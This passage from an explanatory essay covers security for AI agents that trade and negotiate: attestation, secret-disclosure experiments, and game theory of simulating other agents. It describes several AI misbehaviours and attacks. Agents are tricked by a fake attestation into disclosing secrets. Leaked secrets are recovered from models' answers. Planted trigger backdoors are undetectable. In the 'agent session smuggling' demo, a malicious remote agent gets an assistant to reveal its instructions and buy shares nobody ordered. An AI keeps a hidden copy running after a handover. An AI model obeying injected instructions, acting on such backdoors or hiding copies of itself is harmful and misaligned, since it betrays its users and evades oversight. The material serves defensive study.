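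An inventor with a more valuable idea could reveal only part of it. In the model, an inventor with an invention worth $4 million reveals $2.86 million worth of it. But many inventions are hard to divide this way. For example, half a chemical formula may be worth nothing.

Stephenson and colleagues estimate that real cloud companies could protect a secret worth about $1 billion. They assume five providers, three of which must collude, and a 0.5 percent chance of detecting each breach. They set the penalty at $7.5 billion per provider, assuming a detected breach would destroy its entire TEE business. They also assume that larger conspiracies are disproportionately easy to notice. Without that assumption, the formula gives about $340 million.

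Even the lower figure looks too high, because the thief could be a technician rather than the company. A technician with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment can steal an attestation key without risking a multibillion-dollar business. The limit is proportional to the penalty, so in the worked example the limit would fall to $286,000 if three technicians each risked $100,000.

Splitting the secret protects a stored invention better than one that agents are discussing, because a language model has to read the invention to explain it. One machine will hold the whole text during the negotiation unless the providers run the model jointly on their separate shares, which is far slower. If one machine holds the whole text, a single breach is enough to expose the invention, and the limit in the worked example drops to $250,000.

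### Ten models and ten inventions

NDAI agreements help only if the inventor's agent explains the invention. Bottazzi and Park first tested the idea with a matchmaking app, but personal profiles varied too much for them to score the results reliably. They then used the board game Diplomacy, where players negotiate alliances and the secrets are their planned moves. They expected sealed negotiations to produce more alliances, but language-model players formed fewer and weaker ones. Bottazzi and Park suspected that the agents didn't recognise when they were in a protected environment, and designed their experiment with ten models to test this.

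In that experiment, published in March 2026, each model acted as an inventor's agent, and a buyer's agent asked it for the full technical details of the invention. Every prompt explained the theory of NDAI agreements and told the inventor's agent to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak. Some agents were also told that they weren't in a TEE and that their messages might leak. The rest were told that they were in a TEE, and received either no evidence of this, a passing attestation from a tool, or a failing attestation.

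The experiment had 2,000 runs, covering ten models, ten inventions and four conditions, with five repetitions of each combination. The disclosure score, from 0 to 1, is the share of the invention's listed secret details that a reply revealed.

| Model | No TEE | Claim only | Passing attestation | Failing attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
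| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 |
| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 |
| **Average** | **0.303** | **0.445** | **0.468** | **0.091** |

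Average disclosure hardly changed between the bare claim and the passing attestation, but only because large changes in individual models cancelled out. Seven models disclosed more after the attestation passed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed more than twice as much. The other three disclosed less, and GPT-4o's score fell from 0.750 to 0.219. A failing attestation reduced disclosure for every model, but GPT-5.2 still disclosed more after a failed attestation than Claude Opus 4.6 did under any condition.

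### Disclosure as a measure of belief

Bottazzi and Park treat higher disclosure as a sign that the agent believes its environment is secure. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, and two of their results fit it poorly.

Disclosure was lowest after a failed attestation, averaging 0.091, compared with 0.303 when the prompt stated that there was no TEE. The agents may have taken the contradiction between the claim of a TEE and the tool's result as a sign of an attack. That would be a sensible reaction, but it would mean that disclosure depended on how dangerous the situation seemed in general, not only on whether the agents believed they were in a TEE.

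GPT-4o's behaviour after a passing attestation is also awkward to explain. At least half of its replies disclosed nothing, although its average score was 0.219. The model may not have accepted the attestation as proof that the environment was secure. But a reply that reported the successful check and asked for the buyer's terms would also score 0, even if the model had accepted the attestation.

Models also disclose secrets for reasons unrelated to security. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 open-weight models negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a simulated person. The experiment involved no claim about a TEE. The models revealed the person's reservation price in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations, depending on the model. Disclosure is expensive when the counterparty fully exploits it, as Liu's did. A simple rule-based agent captured 70 percent of the available gain, but none when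 it added one sentence stating its reservation price.

Telling an agent what to keep secret may not help much either. *MAGPIE* (2025), a benchmark in which several agents negotiate, gave some agents a list of private items and penalties for revealing them, while others had to work out what was sensitive. The list reduced leakage by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

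A better test would measure the same belief in many ways. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) did this for other subjects, such as whether a patient has kidney disease or a player in a party game is secretly the werewolf. For each of 500 cases per subject, they asked a model 16 questions, including some that called for a probability, a practical decision or a bet. They then inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. The predictions were accurate for the most capable models and much worse for weaker ones. A model's stated probability was a fairly good measure of the inferred belief.

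Researchers could use the same method on inventors' agents. They could ask an agent how likely it is to be in a TEE, offer it bets on this at various odds, and measure how much it reveals about inventions of low and high value. If a single probability predicted all its responses, its disclosures would be much better evidence of what it believes.

### The experiment as a simulated environment

None of the 2,000 runs took place in a TEE. The "attestation" was a few lines of text that Bottazzi and Park wrote, including a statement that the check had passed and the name of a real Intel technology. The experiment was therefore itself a simulated environment. Together, the false claim and the invented attestation raised average disclosure from 0.303 to 0.468, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.184 to 0.640.

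Bottazzi and Park defend the design by arguing that a model can rely only on the text it receives. They also had a practical reason for it, because nobody outside a real NDAI negotiation could read the replies to score them. The argument is a fair defence of the experiment, but this reliance on text is a problem for an inventor who wants the agent to decide when it is safe to disclose the invention, because a dishonest host controls that text.

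Bottazzi and Park hope that training or better evidence will help agents match how much they disclose to the quality of the evidence. Training could teach an agent to ignore a claim made without evidence, which would be an improvement. But any training that makes the agent more open in a real TEE also makes it more open in a perfect imitation of one.

The $1 million invention also gives a rough estimate of what an inventor loses by leaving the decision to the agent. The estimate treats the disclosure score as the share of the invention's value that the agent reveals, although the score actually counts technical details. It also assumes that the buyer gets only what the agent has revealed. The inventor could earn $400,000 alone, so full disclosure in a real TEE creates a gain of $600,000 for the two sides to split.

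| Agent after a passing attestation | Gain from a deal in a real TEE | Value leaked in a fake TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses everything | $600,000 | $1 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.640) | $240,000 | $640,000 |
| Average of the ten models (0.468) | $68,000 | $468,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (0.250) | None | $250,000 |

A cautious agent loses most or all of the gain from the deal and still leaks part of the invention in a fake TEE.

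### Checking before the agent has the secret

The inventor can avoid this trade-off by verifying the TEE from outside and sending the invention last, just as the buyer of the machine part sent the price ceiling last. The inventor can then tell the agent to explain the invention fully, and the agent never has to judge its surroundings.

Other industries already require a device to pass attestation before they release a secret to it. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wants to hide a machine-learning model from the customers who buy its devices. Each device holds an encrypted copy of the model, and the manufacturer sends the decryption key only after the device passes attestation. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a similar procedure for companies that run their models on someone else's graphics processors. The check is automatic, so an inventor could also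 have a small server run it.

The buyer also needs to check the TEE, since the buyer's budget and instructions are secret too. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026) describes data clean rooms, where several companies combine confidential data for a joint analysis. Each company verifies the program before sending anything, and whoever uses the results also verifies it.

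A valid attestation is useful only if both sides know what the attested program does. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* recommends tying the measurement to source code that experts have audited and anyone can compile into exactly the same program. This is difficult if the buyer wants to keep its agent's code secret. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), attestation alone can't show that secret code is trustworthy. The two sides could instead agree on a public program that confines both agents and controls everything that leaves the TEE. Each side would then supply its negotiating strategy as private data.

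The language models must also run inside a TEE, because an outside model provider could otherwise read the invention. Grigor and colleagues consider TEEs well suited to models that an agent runs itself, but not to models it reaches over the internet, because the provider would have to rebuild its service. Schlegel and Sun cite a performance loss of no more than 7 percent for models running in the protected mode of Nvidia's Hopper processors, so speed shouldn't be a major obstacle.

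An attestation can go out of date before a negotiation ends. Mihalcea warns that it describes a machine only at the time of the check, and that the machine's configuration may change afterwards. An AI agent should therefore produce fresh attestation evidence before making a payment. Repeated checks shorten the period in which a change can go unnoticed, but can't eliminate it.

An agent that receives the secret early may leak it even if ordered to stay silent until the check is complete, because a model can reveal a secret without mentioning it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number to protect. All eight refused every direct request for it. The researchers then sent harmless, unrelated requests and trained a small model to guess the secret from the answers. In the best cases, they recovered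 every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82 percent of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6.

Fairoze and colleagues think this happens because a model avoids the number it is protecting, which leaves a detectable gap in its other answers. Longer instructions to keep the secret made the leak much worse. When Claude Opus 4.6 had a one-line instruction, the attack did no better than chance, but when it had a detailed confidentiality policy, the attack guessed 64 percent of the digits correctly. The attacker has to know the secret's length, and two of the eight models resisted the attack when the secret had four or more digits. Still, an inventor shouldn't give the agent even a minimum price before the attestation check is complete.

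## Accepting an agent sent by someone else

A seller that lets a visiting agent run on its server also risks the agent stealing data, overloading the machine or placing orders that the agent's owner never wanted. Before starting the agent, the seller would like to know who sent it, what code it contains, what state it is in and what it will do, but no single check can establish all four.

| Question | Check | What can still go wrong |
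|---|---|---|
| Who sent it? | The owner's signature | The owner is dishonest, or an earlier host changed the unsigned parts |
| What code is it? | A hash, compared with that of a known program | The known program has a hidden flaw |
| What state is it in? | State appraisal, a test of the agent's stored data on arrival | The data is false but plausible |
| What will it do? | A sandbox, which blocks forbidden actions | The agent misuses permitted actions |
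| What will it do? | Proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof that it obeys a stated rule | The rule doesn't cover the harm |

Farmer, Guttman and Swarup judged in *Security for Mobile Agents* (1996) that familiar methods could already show who wrote an agent, who sent it and whether its code had been altered. The author signs the program, and the sender signs it again together with any data that won't change on the trip. They thought checking the agent's state would need new methods. They also thought a host could never reliably tell an agent from its clone, because an agent can't safely carry its own key and the signed parts of both copies are identical. A seller who offers one discount per agent could therefore give it to many copies of the same agent.

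### Honest code, corrupted state

Farmer and colleagues imagine a travel agency's agent that a customer sends out to book two seats. It visits United Airlines and then American Airlines, compares fares and makes the reservation. Suppose American is cheaper. While the agent is on United's server, United changes the number of seats in the agent's memory from two to 100. The agent then reserves 100 seats at American's low fare. American's flight now looks full, so later customers have to book with United.

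American could have checked the travel agency's signature and the hash of the code, and both checks would have succeeded because nobody had changed the code. A sandbox wouldn't have stopped the agent either, since reserving seats was the agent's job.

An earlier host can even make an agent work against its sender. Suppose a company's trusted computer sends an agent to list the programs running on an untrusted machine. The agent stores the address of the machine it will inspect and the address of the computer it will report to.

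1. The untrusted machine swaps the two addresses and resets the agent to the start of its program.
2. It sends the agent back to the trusted computer.
3. The agent follows its original instructions, lists the programs on the trusted computer and delivers the list to the untrusted machine.

State appraisal is meant to catch such changes. The agent's author writes a test that every host runs before starting the agent. The test has to come from someone who knows the application, because a host that has never seen the agent can't know that 100 seats is an absurd number. The author signs the test together with the code, so a dishonest host can't weaken it.

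If the airline agent's test allows up to nine seats, it rejects an order for 100, but United could still change the customer's order from two seats to nine. The customer's signature is a better defence for data that never has to change, such as the number of seats, but it can't protect the data the agent collects along the way. If the second airline raises its rival's recorded fare from $580 to $620, the new figure looks as reasonable as the old one. Farmer and colleagues therefore recommend that the agent make its important decisions on a neutral machine, such as the customer's own.

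State appraisal is even harder for a language-model agent because its state is mostly text. A host can check that a signed spending limit is intact, but an invented conversation, like those that researchers planted in the memories of ElizaOS agents, can look just like a real one. Signing every entry in the agent's history would show who wrote it, but not whether it was true.

### Rules with a proof attached

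A host can also restrict what a visiting program can do. Farmer and colleagues describe Safe-Tcl, a programming language that limits untrusted code to a harmless subset of its commands, and Java, which checks compiled code as it loads in case a malicious compiler produced it. They consider the Safe-Tcl approach reasonable in some situations but inflexible, because a program limited to harmless commands often can't do much work.

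Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the mid-1990s, allows more freedom. Applied to the airline agent, it works like this:

1. The airline publishes a rule in a precise logical language, for example that a visiting agent never reserves more than nine seats.
2. The agent's author constructs a proof that the program obeys the rule, and sends the proof with the program.
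3. The airline's software works out from the received code exactly what needs proving, then checks the proof step by step.
4. If every step is valid, the airline runs the agent.

Checking a proof is quick and mechanical, even when finding it is difficult. The airline doesn't have to trust the author or even know who it is. If an earlier host has altered the code, either the proof no longer matches the code and the airline rejects the agent, or the altered code still obeys the rule.

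The proof may depend on the agent's starting state. If it assumes that the stored number of seats is nine or less, the airline has to check that number when the agent arrives. The author can make the airline's check unnecessary by having the program check the number itself just before it books.

*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* suggests that formal verification could also be useful among future AI agents that pass code to each other, much as bacteria exchange genes. An agent could then accept a new skill from a stranger if the skill came with a suitable proof. However, somebody must first write the rule to be proved in logic. This is easy for "never reserves more than nine seats", but nobody knows how to do it for "bargains honestly".

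### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In a language-model agent, the ordinary software around the model could carry a proof, but the decisions come from a neural network, which is made of billions of numbers called weights. No line of code sets out when the network should accept an offer. A hash can confirm that the weights are the same ones somebody tested last month, but a test covers only the inputs the tester tried. Whoever trained the network may have given it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a secret kind of input.

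Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can hide a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. It could sell this service to applicants. A marketplace that installed someone else's agent to approve orders on credit would face the same danger.

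They give two kinds of construction, one of which works on any model and uses digital signatures. The altered model checks for a valid signature hidden in the fine details of the input and changes its answer if it finds one. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. An examiner who can only send inputs and read answers can't find even one input on which the two models differ, because that would require forging a signature. Collecting some of the attacker's doctored inputs doesn't help the examiner make new ones. This guarantee doesn't cover an examiner who can read the weights.

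The other construction does. The trainer runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. The examiner may see the weights, the data and even those random numbers, and still can't efficiently tell the result from an honest one. But the proof covers only simple networks:

- For Random Fourier Features, a method that passes the input through randomly chosen waves, detecting the backdoor would mean solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. That problem is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.
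- For networks with a single hidden layer, the proof relies on the difficulty of finding a small, fully connected group that somebody has hidden in a large random network.

### Replies to the 2022 result

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to language models, under stronger cryptographic assumptions. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) adapts the tampered-randomness method to modern image classifiers. In one test, the trigger made a backdoored network mistake ships for trucks 93 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a clean network. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 94 to 91 percent, which a buyer with a clean network for comparison might notice. In a test on pictures of blood cells, the trigger worked 96 percent of the time and ordinary accuracy stayed at 98 percent.

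*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) criticises the 2022 backdoor construction based on Continuous Learning With Errors because its key gives the attacker no real advantage. Small changes to the input often cause neural networks to make mistakes even without a backdoor, and somebody without the key can efficiently find changes that work better than the attacker's. The paper presents backdoors whose keys provably give an exponentially large advantage.

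*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more encouraging reply. It considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. For the backdoor to work, the training procedure has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same thing, so the attacker cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

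Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. When the rule was easy, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. Neither did better than chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The defender needs access to the weights and many known triggers, which may be hard to get before an attack. More importantly for a seller, the argument doesn't apply to someone who chooses the weights or the random numbers directly. The sender of a finished agent can choose both, so the argument gives the seller little assurance.

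Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three defenses that don't require finding the backdoor. The receiver can have the trainer prove that it carried out the training correctly, using random numbers that the receiver supplied or that several parties generated together. This takes much more computation than ordinary training, and works only if the receiver already knows which training method it wants. The receiver can also train the model a little further, but the signature-based backdoors can survive this. Finally, adding random noise to each input can destroy the trigger, but only if the receiver knows roughly how large the trigger is. Similarly, a marketplace could round every order to the nearest $10 to remove a signal hidden in the cents, but the attacker could have hidden it in the delivery address instead.

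An order limit enforced outside the model still works against a backdoor.

### A remote agent that only sends messages

The receiver can avoid these problems by refusing to run foreign agents. A foreign agent then stays on its owner's machine and sends messages, as most language-model agents do today. But if the receiver uses its own language-model agent to read those messages, instructions in them can change that agent's behaviour.

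Palo Alto Networks, a security company, demonstrated such an attack, which it named agent session smuggling. It used Agent2Agent, an open standard that lets agents from different companies converse and remember earlier messages. A financial assistant with access to a customer's portfolio asked a remote research assistant for news about the AI market. The research assistant was malicious and started a conversation instead of answering straight away.

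In one demonstration, an outside agent asked a financial assistant a series of harmless-looking follow-up questions, and the assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and its whole conversation with the customer. The activity log has 17 entries between the original request and the final answer. The customer would normally see only the answer, which contained the expected news.

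In another attack, the research assistant claimed it needed some extra steps to process the request. The financial assistant carried them out and bought ten shares the customer hadn't ordered. Palo Alto Networks assumed the attacker already knew about the financial assistant's buying tool, perhaps from the earlier attack.

Both examples were staged, and the company reported no success rate and hadn't seen the attack in real use. Any agent that trusts its conversation partner could make the same mistake, whether or not it uses Agent2Agent. Unlike a poisoned web page, a rogue agent can adapt to each reply.

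The company suggests signed identity cards for agents, which would stop a stranger from posing as a known research service, but not a known service from turning malicious. It also suggests comparing each message with the original request and ending the conversation if it drifts off the subject. That might catch an order to buy shares in the middle of a news request. A question about the customer's investments would be harder to catch, because it could plausibly help in choosing the news. Having the customer approve trades outside the conversation is the most reliable of these defences, but it doesn't stop the leak of information.

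### Acting as someone else's agent

Remote trading also depends on knowing whose agent is sending the messages. Many services identify an agent by an access token, a secret string that the agent sends with every request. Anyone who copies the token can act as the agent.

In early 2026 this happened at Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz could read about 1.5 million tokens in the forum's exposed database. An outsider with a token could edit or delete an agent's posts and insert malicious instructions under its name. The database also held private messages and almost 35,000 owners' email addresses, which could help an attacker make a fraud convincing. Moltbook later fixed the flaw.

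Moltbook wasn't a market, but a trading service that made the same mistake would let outsiders place orders in other people's names. Signatures would be safer than tokens because the service would store only public keys, which a thief can't use to sign orders.

The number of agents was also misleading, because about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each. If a buyer's agent finds 50 other agents recommending a seller, one person may control all 50, even if every account is genuine.

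### How could two AIs prove their source code?

Writers on the theory of advanced AI have long discussed a more ambitious check, in which two AIs that don't trust each other prove to each other what programs they are running. *Proof of Collusion* explains that this would be valuable because agents that can read each other's source code can cooperate even in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. For example, a player could submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can cheat without losing the other's cooperation.

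An AI can show one program and run another. Tim Freeman proposed that an AI should let a new machine replace it instead of trying to prove anything about itself. The AI and the one it is dealing with both watch the construction and confirm that the new machine runs the agreed program. The original AI then hands over all its resources and shuts down.

Wei Dai proposed using a similar process to merge both AIs into one. *Trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) starts with two companies that can either trade or merge. Merging avoids some of the continual bargaining and contract enforcement that trading requires, but the merged company's managers and employees may pursue their own interests instead of the company's. A merged AI wouldn't have that problem. The two original AIs would have to check it only once, while they built it, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what an existing AI runs. Dai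 suggested that a whole society of AIs might merge into one for this reason.

Dai assumed that the merged AI would pursue a weighted average of the two AIs' goals, but soon found cases in which the two would refuse to merge. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), two AIs find a safe whose contents are worth 3 units to each of them. Trying a combination costs a dollar that could otherwise buy something worth 2 units. Each AI is 90 percent sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind.

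- Separately, each AI expects 0.9 · 3 = 2.7 units from trying its own combination, which is more than 2, so it tries.
- A merged AI that averages their beliefs gives each combination a 45 percent chance. It expects 0.45 · 3 = 1.35 units from either one, so it tries neither.

Conflicting goals cause a similar problem. Suppose one AI succeeds only if at least 60 percent of the universe becomes paperclips, and the other only if at least 60 percent becomes staples. A merged AI would pursue whichever goal had the better chance, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. Both might accept a machine that chose a goal by coin toss, but under standard decision theory, a coin toss is never better than the best single option. Dai concluded that the theory suits individuals better than groups. The two AIs can avoid the problem by agreeing on what the new machine should do in each case, as people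 do in a contract, instead of averaging their goals.

### What joint construction requires

Joint construction needs a site that neither AI controls and parts, including the chips, that both can inspect. Otherwise one side could add a device like the interposers that steal keys from server memory. Both also have to watch the whole process, because one side could replace a component in a few unobserved minutes.

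One AI could also cheat during the transfer of resources by keeping its own while the other hands its over. The builders can program the new machine so that, if either AI fails to deliver, the machine acts exactly as the honest one would have acted alone. This removes most of the risk but doesn't reveal hidden resources. An AI could hand over everything visible and leave a copy of itself running elsewhere, and watching one machine can't rule out a second.

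One proposed alternative to building new hardware is to time the other side's computer. Suppose a test program takes eight seconds on a certain chip and at least 16 on any machine that imitates it. An answer after nine seconds suggests that the program ran directly on the real chip. The method requires exact knowledge of the chip, and it fails if the other side has secretly built a faster chip. As with the timing tests for relayed attestations, the answer could also come from a different machine.

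*Joey Marcellino's Shortform* raises a more basic objection. The "source code" of an advanced AI would probably be a neural network, and it isn't clear that anyone could prove useful statements about it with a feasible amount of computation. Work on backdoors strengthens this objection. Even if two AIs both watched every step of the construction, one could install a backdoor by supplying the weights or choosing the random numbers for training. To prevent this, they would have to train the network together, with jointly generated random numbers, or give the new machine a simple program that both can fully understand.

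Trading firms can already do something similar on a small scale by running a short public program that carries out their deal in a TEE at a neutral cloud company. Attestation replaces watching the construction, and the firms don't have to prove anything about their own AI systems, which would be far harder to check.

### Sending the agent or keeping it at home

An owner who sends the complete agent lets the seller check it thoroughly, but the seller can then also run the agent any number of times and find its ceiling with the ten quotes. Knowing that the seller can do this may also change how the agent should bargain.

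If the owner runs the agent on their own computers, the seller receives only its messages. This prevents the seller from copying the agent, but also from inspecting it, so the seller has to judge it by its signature and messages.

A compromise is to split the agent into a public program and a private strategy, and run both in a TEE that the seller doesn't control. The seller can inspect the public program or demand a proof that it enforces a maximum order size. The seller never learns whether the strategy is honest, but knows that the strategy can't exceed that limit.

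For an ordinary purchase, the seller does not need even this much. A seller of machine parts only has to know that the order binds the buyer and that the money will arrive. A signed order and a bank's confirmation establish both, so the seller does not need to know anything about the agent that chose the part.

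## A trading partner that can simulate you

A counterparty that can test an agent before trading may accept a deal it would otherwise refuse, and then both sides gain. But when a seller copies a buyer's agent to find the highest price it will pay, only the seller gains. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies when simulation helps and when it hurts. In its model, two players each choose a move, but one of them, the simulator, may first pay a fixed cost to run the other's program and learn exactly what it will do. The model assumes that the program can't tell a simulation from the real interaction, or can't act on the difference.

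### Alice, Bobble and $100,000

Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI that would manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. But Bobble may have told the AI to defect by faking a malfunction and taking the whole $150,000.

Without simulation, Alice should walk out, because Bobble would earn six times as much by defecting as by cooperating. If Bobble shares some of the AI's code, Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox. She then hands over the money only if the AI cooperates in the test.

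| Alice's choice | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Walk out | Both get $0 | Both get $0 |
| Trust blindly | Alice +$25,000, Bobble +$25,000 | Alice −$100,000, Bobble +$150,000 |
| Simulate first | Alice +$18,000, Bobble +$25,000 | Alice −$7,000, Bobble $0 |

If Alice always simulated Bobble, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save $7,000 by skipping the simulation. If she always skipped it, Bobble would defect. So the deal is stable only if both sides are unpredictable. A player will mix two choices only if both pay equally well on average, which gives one equation for each side.

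Let *d* be the probability that Bobble defects. Alice's average gains are

- from trusting blindly: 25,000·(1 − *d*) − 100,000·*d*
- from simulating: 25,000·(1 − *d*) − 7,000

These are equal when 100,000·*d* = 7,000, so Bobble defects 7 percent of the time.

Let *s* be the probability that Alice simulates. Cooperating earns Bobble $25,000 whether she simulates or not. Defecting earns it $150,000 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates, for an average of $150,000·(1 − *s*). The two payoffs are equal when 1 − *s* = 1/6, so Alice simulates with probability 5/6.

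Alice's average gain is 0.93 · $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250, and Bobble's is $25,000. Without a deal, neither would gain anything. Alice still loses her savings about 1.2 percent of the time, when Bobble defects and she has skipped the test.

This result isn't guaranteed, because the game has another kind of equilibrium (a situation in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone). If Bobble defects at least 72 percent of the time, a test costs Alice more than it earns her on average, so she walks out without simulating. Bobble then gets nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to change. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player, cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both, but they don't prove that the players will reach it.

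### Cheaper simulation, but no more of it

If the price of a test falls from $7,000 to $1,000, Alice doesn't test more often, because her 5/6 comes from Bobble's equation, which doesn't contain the price of a test. The lower price changes Bobble's behaviour instead.

| Cost of simulating | Alice simulates | Bobble defects | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5/6 of the time | 1% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
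| $7,000 | 5/6 of the time | 7% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 5/6 of the time | 15% | $6,250 | $25,000 |

If the cost is above $20,000, Alice would lose money on average, so she walks out. Bobble therefore gains a lot by bringing the cost below $20,000, but nothing by lowering it further. Kovařík and colleagues show that the same pattern holds in every game of this kind, except at a limited number of costs where the equilibrium changes abruptly.

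### Haggling over a fixed surplus

The 2023 paper proves that in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, simulation can't help the simulated player or hurt the simulator. Haggling is similar when the two sides are certain to trade, because the price only divides a fixed surplus between them.

Suppose the seller of the machine part could get $600 for it elsewhere, and the buyer's ceiling is equally likely to be $680 or $740. The seller can make only one offer. An offer of $680 always succeeds and gains the seller $80. An offer of $740 succeeds half the time and gains $70 on average. Without simulation, the seller therefore offers $680, and a buyer who would have paid $740 keeps $60. A seller who simulates the buyer's agent offers exactly its ceiling and gains $110 on average. The part is sold either way, so simulation creates no value and only moves an average of $30 from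 the buyer to the seller.

This calculation assumes that the agent's ceiling is what the part is worth to its owner. An owner who expects a simulation can set a lower ceiling. If the agent can't go above $610, a seller who simulates it learns that holding out for more is pointless, and $610 is still better for the seller than the $600 available elsewhere. The simulation then helps the buyer, because it makes the agent's limit credible. The zero-sum result doesn't apply, because both sides would lose if the sale fell through. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer give an abstract example in which free and voluntary simulation can reduce the simulator's payoff from 2 to 1 and raise the other player's from 1 to 2.

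This is risky for the owner. The model assumes that the simulator always accepts the best deal available after the test. A real seller with many customers might refuse $610 to discourage others from doing the same, and the owner would then go without a part worth $740 to them. This also works only if the seller believes that the owner won't send a second agent with a higher ceiling.

### Cooperation that needs a secret

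Simulation can also hurt both sides. In another of the 2023 paper's examples, two partners can start a business worth 100 to each. The second partner then protects their share with a four-letter password. The first partner doesn't try to steal that share, because there are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess would send them to jail.

If the first partner can simulate the second, the first can learn the password and take the money. Stealing is worth 200 to the first partner and staying honest is worth 100, so stealing pays whenever the simulation costs less than 100. The second partner expects this and refuses to start the business, so both get nothing. Similarly, an owner who thinks a seller could extract a signing key from the agent might not send the agent, and the seller would lose a customer.

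### Randomness the simulator can't predict

In the 2023 model, a simulation reveals the program's exact move, even if the program chooses at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a simulator who learns only the probability of each move. Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors and picks each move with probability 1/3. A simulator who can predict its random numbers wins every time, but one who learns only the probabilities gains nothing. This protection works only if the agent itself randomises. If the owner instead picks at random among three agents that always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, either kind of simulation reveals the move.

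This protection can make a trustworthy deal impossible. In the 2024 paper's trust game, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's agent and test it for $2,000. She may also have the safer option of trusting it partially, for example by using a country with higher taxes but more secure banks. The agent can't tell which option she has chosen.

| Alice's choice | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
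| Full trust | Both gain $20,000 | Alice −$100,000, Bob +$100,000 |
| Partial trust | Both gain $10,000 | Alice −$25,000, Bob +$25,000 |
| Walk out | Both get $0 | Both get $0 |

Suppose first that partial trust isn't available. If the agent cooperates with probability *p*, full trust earns Alice 20,000·*p* − 100,000·(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when *p* is more than 5/6, or about 83 percent. By the time she sees the test result, she has already spent the $2,000, so she will accept any agent above that level, and Bob has no reason to send a more honest one. But a deal that barely breaks even doesn't repay the cost of the test, so Alice doesn't test. Without tests, Bob does best by sending an agent that always defects, so Alice walks out.

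The deal can go ahead if Alice also has the option of partial trust. If Bob's agent cooperates less than about 88 percent of the time, Alice does better with partial trust, and Bob earns less. At 88 percent, she earns about $5,900 on average from full trust, which is enough to pay for a test. In equilibrium, Bob sends the agent that cooperates 88 percent of the time in 92 percent of cases and one that always defects in the other 8 percent. Alice tests 31 percent of the time and otherwise chooses partial trust without a test. On average, she gains about $3,400 and Bob gains about $17,200. Buyers can often arrange something similar, for example by ordering one part before they order a hundred.

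Kovařík and colleagues also prove that learning only the probabilities can't produce a deal that is better for both if the simulated agent sees the simulator's move before acting. But this weaker form of simulation does less harm in the password example, because the second partner can choose the password at random, and the first then learns only that every password is equally likely.

An agent on a seller's server gets this protection only if the seller can't roll it back and try again.

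### If the agent can tell

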